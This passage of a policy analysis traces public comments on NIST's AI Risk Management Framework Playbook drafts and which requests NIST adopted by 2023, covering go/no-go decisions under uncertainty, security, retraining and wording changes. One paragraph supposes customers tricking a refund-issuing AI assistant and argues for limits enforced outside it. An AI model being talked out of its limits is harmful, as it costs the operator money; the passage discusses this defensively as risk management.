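These factors matter because assessing one deployment at a time can miss them. People wrongly rejected by one lender's model because they recently moved house can apply elsewhere, but if most lenders use the same model, they may be unable to borrow at all, even though each lender's own assessment shows the same small error rate. A lender usually doesn't know which models its competitors have bought. The company selling the model is much better placed to know, so the factors would have been more useful if Berkeley had indicated which ones developers should assess and which they should leave to their customers.

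### Deciding about a system with no track record

Under Map 5.2, an organisation estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each possible impact it has listed. The evidence can include past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and stakeholder feedback. The organisation then makes a go/no-go decision under Map 5.3. The Federation of American Scientists thought this approach reasonable for most AI but argued that it would underestimate the risks of especially advanced models. Such models can show emergent behaviour, meaning abilities that smaller models lacked, and there may be no relevant past uses from which to estimate the danger.

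The problem is clearest when an organisation estimates risk in the usual way, by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. A model with a new ability has no incidents on record, so a careless assessor puts the likelihood near zero, and the estimated risk is then near zero however severe the harm could be. The organisation makes a "go" decision having learned nothing about whether the model is safe.

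The Federation of American Scientists proposed an extra sentence for Map 5.2, under which organisations with limited relevant data should aim for an "upper bound" on negative impacts, for example by "limiting the scale of an AI system's influence" until they can guarantee a low enough risk. Organisations can partly control how much harm a system could do, even when nobody can estimate how likely that harm is.

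Suppose a retailer wants a new AI assistant to issue refunds but doesn't know how often customers will trick it. If it limits the trial to 1,000 customers, with one refund each of at most $50, it can't lose more than $50,000 in refunds, even if every customer cheats. The retailer can go ahead if it is willing to lose that much, or cut the trial to 400 customers if it will accept a loss of only $20,000. For this to work, the retailer must set its tolerance beforehand, enforce the limits outside the assistant so that nobody can talk the assistant out of them, and give someone the authority to stop the trial.

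The method is harder to apply in other cases. Elsewhere in its letter, the Federation raised the harm of false statements about named people. Such a statement has no obvious maximum cost, and others can repeat it long after the trial ends. A developer also can't limit the use of a model after releasing it for anyone to download.

The retailer must also decide when to lift the limit. If 1,000 customers use the assistant without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With ten million customers, that would mean 30,000 incidents. The retailer should therefore expand in stages. Even then, it can't meet the proposed sentence's requirement to "guarantee" a low risk, because people may use the system differently once it is widely available.

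ITI, by contrast, wanted the framework to make clear that an unmeasurable risk is not necessarily a high one, and that "the absence of data should not be treated as justification for halting" all use of a technology. A capped trial is compatible with ITI's position because the organisation can use the system and collect the missing data. The two would still disagree when no cap is possible. The Federation's reasoning then supports "no-go", at least where the worst outcome is catastrophic, while ITI would want more than a lack of evidence before stopping.

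The Federation of American Scientists asked NIST for a method for these catastrophic cases too, and recommended the same paper that Berkeley had adapted, but did not propose a method of its own. NIST would also have had to clarify the wording of Map 5.3, which compares "benefits versus impacts". In notes on NIST's second draft, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade pointed out that NIST had already divided impacts into positive and negative, so it was unclear what organisations should weigh against the benefits. UC Berkeley similarly thought NIST was using "impact" where it meant "risk" or "potential impact".

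### Security once a system is in use

Limits on a system's use also fail if someone steals the model. The Federation of American Scientists warned that the theft of a high-risk system could be catastrophic and asked for the Govern guidance to cover information security. It suggested that organisations use the four tiers of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which describe how rigorously they manage cybersecurity risk, and aim for higher tiers for riskier AI. UC Berkeley wanted organisations to consider security vulnerabilities among a system's limitations in Map 1.1. It expected NIST to cover them more fully under Measure but thought they affected which uses a system was suitable for.

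Majumdar and colleagues were more concerned about what happens after someone finds a problem, and wanted the Playbook to call for model owners to respond as quickly as possible. Their example was Codex, an OpenAI model that suggests code to programmers. Some of its suggestions introduced security vulnerabilities, and they said Microsoft took months just to acknowledge the issue. They thought Google was right to act fast when it removed primates from the labels its image classifier could give users' photos, though they considered the fix crude. Speed is a good rule for a first response, such as warning users or switching off a feature, but a lasting repair may take longer because a hurried change to a model can cause new errors.

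They also found no mention in the Playbook of scheduled retraining and redeployment. Both can address model drift, in which a model becomes less reliable as conditions move away from those in its training data. For example, a filter trained on last year's malware may miss this year's. Singleton similarly asked whether Govern 5 should include a continuous review in case a model becomes "incorrect over time". A fixed schedule won't suit every system, because the malware filter may need retraining every week and a model that reads printed postcodes hardly ever. It would be better to monitor performance and retrain when it falls below a set level, with a schedule as a backstop.

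Much of this would fit better under Measure and Manage, so the absence of those functions explains part of the gap. But an organisation has to decide in advance who can shut a system down and how quickly someone must answer a report, and those are matters for Govern. In their comments on the framework, Sheh and colleagues also wanted organisations to be able to trace and reverse decisions that a compromised system had already made, which neither a fast reply nor retraining would achieve. Their example was an AI that advises on parole, where repairing the model does not help a prisoner whom it has already wrongly advised against releasing.

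## What changed by January 2023 and afterwards

NIST changed the website first. According to its audit log, in October 2022 NIST added a search function and posted Govern, Map and a section called Terms as PDFs. The Federation of American Scientists had asked for a searchable, printable Playbook, and UC Berkeley had asked for a single PDF, so both got much of what they wanted within weeks of the deadline. However, the log gives only the month of each change, and NIST may have planned these features before the letters arrived.

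NIST published version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023. That month it also released revised Govern, Map and Terms material and the first Measure and Manage material, requesting comments on the latter two functions by 27 February. This material was still provisional. OODA Loop's trade-press article on the release, *NIST Makes Available the Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, calls it the "current draft".

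NIST had also invited comments on the Playbook at its workshop on 18 and 19 October 2022. According to the log, the January revision of Govern and Map was based on feedback "received before October 2022", which, taken literally, excludes anything said at the workshop. NIST's pages on the Playbook do not describe the workshop discussion, and the NIST FAQ still includes the invitation to comment there.

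### How to trace a request

NIST does not appear to have published replies to individual comments. UC Berkeley had suggested that NIST give feedback to people who submitted material so they could revise and resubmit it, but there is no sign in the log that NIST did so. The best remaining evidence of how NIST responded is the Playbook's wording. Many letters quote the August draft, so a reader can compare those quotations with the current text, then check whether NIST logged a later edit to the same entry.

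Kaminski and Haugh had objected to the word "firewall" in a Govern 2.1 sentence on independent oversight, which ended "so efforts cannot be easily bypassed or ignored". In the current text, NIST's *Govern*, such oversight may help to "bolster risk management functions, so efforts are not easily bypassed or ignored". The ending is almost the same, so NIST evidently kept the sentence and removed the word "firewall". Govern 2.1 isn't on NIST's list of entries edited in March 2023, so the change probably dates from January.

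Where NIST logged a March edit, the current wording may date from two months after the January release. The log also omits edits to at least three entries. It ends in August 2023, but Govern 4.1, Govern 4.2 and Map 5.1 cite papers published in 2024. But a sentence that was in the Playbook in August 2022 and is still there now was almost certainly there in January 2023.

Even a close match doesn't prove that a letter caused a change. NIST's staff may have had the same idea, or found it in another of the 76 submissions.

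Readers also need to match entries by subject, because NIST renumbered some of them. Govern grew from fifteen outcomes to nineteen. Map still has eighteen, but the draft's Map 5.2, on the likelihood and magnitude of impacts, is now Map 5.1. The draft's Map 5.3, on weighing benefits against impacts, is no longer in Map.

### Edits to the framework's outcomes

Some requests concerned the outcomes, which are part of the framework. Changes to the outcomes are the easiest to date, because version 1.0 has a fixed publication date and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) reproduces its text. Most of the changes to the outcomes that Kaminski and Haugh requested appear in that version. An organisation's mission now comes before business value, so Map 1.3 and Map 1.4 swapped places. NIST also added "and documented" to the outcomes on mission and risk tolerance, and changed "classification" to "categorization"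 in Map 2 and Map 3.3.

The number of Map outcomes that call for documentation rose from eleven to fifteen, so NIST seems to have been adding it generally, which makes that match weaker evidence of the letter's influence. The swap and the new term are more distinctive, and the letter fairly likely influenced them.

NIST did not add "foundation model" to the examples in Map 2.1, which are still "classifiers, generative models, recommenders". It also kept the statement in Map 1.2 that opportunities for collaboration "are prioritized", which Kaminski and Haugh had found ambiguous. It is less clear whether NIST adopted their suggested edit to the draft's Map 1.6, on practices and personnel for engaging with stakeholders. The closest outcome is now Map 5.2, which says that such practices and personnel "are in place and documented". NIST's wording differs from theirs but makes clear that an organisation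 has to set them up.

NIST also made changes that other commenters had wanted. Sheh and colleagues had wanted organisations to consider technical capability when setting a system's scope, and Map 3.3 now refers to "the system's capability". UC Berkeley had objected that the phrase "deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" in a Measure outcome could imply that testing could wait until after release. It suggested "the product to be deployed", and NIST now uses "the AI system to be deployed".

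NIST did not always update the Playbook to match the framework. UC Berkeley had asked for plurals such as "purposes" and "tasks", and version 1.0 of the framework uses both, in Map 1.1 and Map 2.1. The Playbook's headings for the same two entries, in the current NIST text, still have "purpose" and "task". A company that reads only the Playbook could still conclude that it should define a single task for a general-purpose model. NIST did correct one copying error that Kaminski and Haugh had spotted, the missing "those" in Map 2.3.

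### Results for the main requests

The last column of the table gives the confidence that the result was already in place in January 2023, not the likelihood that the comment caused it.

| Request | Made by | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put mission before business value in Map 1 | Kaminski and Haugh | Done in the framework | High |
| Add "and documented" to the outcomes on mission and risk tolerance | Kaminski and Haugh | Done in the framework | High |
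| Change "classification" to "categorization" | Kaminski and Haugh | Done in the framework | High |
| Add "foundation model" to Map 2.1 | Kaminski and Haugh | Not done | High |
| Divide the Map 2.1 action into task and method | CSET | Not done | High |
| Remove "firewall" from Govern 2.1 | Kaminski and Haugh | Done | Fairly high: no March edit logged |
| Avoid "should" in Map 1.5 and Map 3.2 | CTIA | Done in both passages | Fairly high: no March edit logged |
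| Connect policies with metrics in Govern 1.2 | Kaminski and Haugh | Done, in nearly the same words | Low: March edit logged |
| Clarify or replace "auditing" in Govern 1.1 | ITI, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Question removed | Low: March edit logged |
| Track data lineage in Govern 6.1 | Kaminski and Haugh | Not done there, but Map 2.3 has a related action | Fairly high for Govern 6.1 |
| Look for misuse cases in Map | UC Berkeley | Partly covered | Low: draft wording mostly unknown |
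| Give a method for go/no-go decisions in Map | Federation of American Scientists | Not done in Map | Fairly high |
| Make three vague actions more specific | Federation of American Scientists | Two unchanged, one reworded | High for the two, fairly high for the third |
| Cite Berkeley's paper in Map 1.1 and Map 5.1 | UC Berkeley | Cited in Map 5.1 and Govern 4.2 | Low: probably added in March |

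### Changes to the Playbook's own wording

The closest match is in Govern 1.2. Kaminski and Haugh wanted its explanation to connect policies with "the underlying metrics, measurements, and tests that are necessary to support them". The current explanation repeats the first eleven of those twelve words, and NIST very likely took them from the letter. But NIST logged an edit to this explanation in March, so the sentence containing them may not have been in the January release. NIST also kept the claim that risk management can be subjective without such policies, which Kaminski and Haugh had doubted.

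Govern 1.4 has a shorter match. One of its current actions is to document and review the use of "different types of transparency tools". NIST edited the actions in this entry in March, so the date of this wording is again uncertain. ITI used the same phrase when it wrote that it wanted developers to try tools such as model cards, which are short documents describing a model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC RFI Response RMF 9 29 22* (2022) also has the phrase, so it is impossible to tell which letter NIST might have drawn on.

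In Govern 1.1, NIST replaced the question that began "when auditing an AI system" with two others, rather than just changing the wording to "assessment" as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had proposed. Organisations can now record whether they have defined the regulatory environment and whether they have reviewed the system for compliance, which they can do without an audit. Both new questions appear twice with tiny differences, such as "minimum requirements" in one version and "applicable requirements" in the other. Perhaps NIST pasted in revised versions in March and forgot to delete the old ones.

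Despite ITI's objection, NIST kept the question in Govern 1.2 about fostering public trust. The question now also appears under Govern 1.7, on decommissioning systems, and Map 4.2, on controls for third-party technology. NIST has not added a note to Govern 1.2 about which records an organisation should keep confidential.

The effect of CTIA's objection to "should" is easier to see. Map 3.2 now states that AI actors "can engage" with external stakeholders when harms are not obvious, where the draft had "should engage". The draft of Map 1.5 stated that go/no-go decisions "should be incorporated" throughout a system's life, and it now states that risk tolerances "inform and support" those decisions. NIST also removed "should" from the explanation of Map 2.1. The word still appears in at least two places, the actions for Govern 1.2 and the explanation of Map 1.1. NIST edited both in March, so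 it may have removed nearly every "should" in January and then reintroduced a couple. NIST also renamed the "Actions" heading "Suggested Actions", and the Playbook's home page now states that the Playbook is not a checklist, as CTIA had requested.

These edits made the text softer without making it more specific. Two of the three actions that the Federation of American Scientists had called vague, those on third-party AI and on inclusivity, remain word for word. The third, on assessing benefits and negative impacts, seems to have become an action in Map 5.1 to "identify and document" their likelihood and magnitude, so an organisation at least knows what to write down. The entry that contains the third-party AI action also suggests more specific policies on what a buyer should know about a vendor's training data and algorithms. It isn't clear whether the draft already had this suggestion,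 because NIST edited the actions for Govern 6.1 in March.

The single action for Map 2.1, which CSET had criticised, still begins "Define and document" and leaves out the methods. Map 1.2 also still includes the multidisciplinary expert teams that CTIA considered out of reach for many organisations.

### Requests for new guidance

Kaminski and Haugh had asked for an action in Govern 6.1 on tracking the lineage of third-party data. Govern 6.1 has no such action, but Map 2.3 includes one to "trace test and training data lineage". NIST didn't log a March edit to Map 2.3, so the action was probably there in January. It may also have been there in August, although Kaminski and Haugh looked for lineage in Map 4.2 and commented on Map 2.3 without mentioning it. The action doesn't fully meet their request, because it covers where a model's data came from but not every place an organisation has used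 a purchased dataset.

The Playbook includes parts of UC Berkeley's proposal on misuse, but not the procedure. The explanation of Map 1.1 warns that people may repurpose or misuse widely deployed tools "regardless of intentions". Map 1.5 has an action on reviewing "off-label" uses, a term UC Berkeley had also used, and Map 5.1 suggests red teaming. No entry explains who should look for misuse and at which stages, or distinguishes attacks on a system from attacks that use it. The Playbook also omits UC Berkeley's question about perverse behaviour that an objective could encourage. That question would have followed an action on unanticipated purposes, which NIST revised to add that organisations should consult experts in human factors and in how technology and society interact. Such experts might well think of the problem, but the Playbook doesn't prompt organisations without them to consider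 it.

The Federation of American Scientists had asked for a method of making go/no-go decisions and for an "upper bound" on harm when an organisation has little data. Map has neither. The sentence introducing go/no-go decisions has moved from Map 5.2 in the draft to Map 5.1, and the text after it has changed slightly. In the draft, organisations that decided to proceed could use the estimated likelihood of harm to assign "oversight resources". Now they can use both likelihood and magnitude to assign resources for testing and evaluation. This is an improvement, since an unlikely harm can still be severe enough to justify extensive testing, but it doesn't help an organisation that can't estimate the likelihood.

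Two other entries come closer to the Federation's concern. Map 2.3 includes an action to check for unplanned capabilities, "such as emergent properties", and then revisit earlier risk management steps. In Map 1.5, NIST suggests that an organisation may consider a "no-go" decision if mapping the risk is "prohibitively difficult". This is in some tension with ITI's view that missing data should not justify halting all use of a technology, although the suggestion is optional and covers only a specific system. The letters don't show whether either passage was already in the draft.

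NIST also dropped the explicit instruction in the draft's Map 5.3 not to deploy a system whose estimated risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance. The closest action in Map now is to identify the maximum risk "above which the system will not be deployed". Guidance on whether to proceed might fit better in Manage, where NIST cites a paper on when not to design, build or deploy a system.

UC Berkeley's smallest request was that NIST cite *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* in Map 1.1 and Map 5.1. NIST cites it in Map 5.1 and Govern 4.2. These citations probably date from March, when NIST logged new references for only three entries in Govern and Map, these two and Govern 1.2. Govern 1.2 now cites a 2023 paper by Jessica Newman, who signed UC Berkeley's letter. The credit isn't UC Berkeley's alone, because the Federation of American Scientists had recommended the same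 paper for the draft's Map 5.2, which became Map 5.1.

### The March 2023 version and later

NIST calls the version it announced on 30 March 2023 the first complete one, although the January release already covered all four functions. The log for March lists edits to 27 entries, with eleven in Govern, eight in Measure, and four each in Map and Manage. NIST edited more entries in Govern than in either Measure or Manage, although it had set the February deadline for comments on those two. These edits also make Govern harder to trace than Map. Eight of the nineteen Govern entries have no logged edit after January, compared with fourteen of the eighteen in Map.

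In March and again in August 2023, NIST added tags for searching by topic and by type of AI actor. These resemble the labels DeepMind had suggested to show readers which sections concerned them. It is less clear whether users can get the tailored view the Federation of American Scientists wanted. On its main page for the Playbook, NIST describes the March version as having filtering options, but on the Playbook's own site, it describes filtering as something future versions "may include".

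The August 2023 update also added a PDF of the whole Playbook, the single file UC Berkeley had asked for. It included a new section for "crosswalks", documents that match the framework to other standards. ITI had asked for this kind of mapping in its letter, but NIST had already asked for contributions of crosswalks when it released the draft.

The August entry is the last in the log. NIST had promised to integrate suggestions twice a year, which would have meant about six more updates by the end of 2026. NIST still gives that schedule in the FAQ and on the Playbook's site ("approximately twice per year"), but on its main page it now promises updates only "as needed". The log also lacks the version numbers that NIST had planned and Sheh and colleagues had wanted for citations.

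NIST is now revising the framework. It will then update the Playbook, according to a notice on the Playbook's site, which gives no date or reason. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for NIST to revise the framework and remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change. If NIST does so, it will have to rewrite or delete much of Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity. That category includes the action on inclusivity that the Federation of American Scientists found too vague in 2022 and NIST has not changed since.
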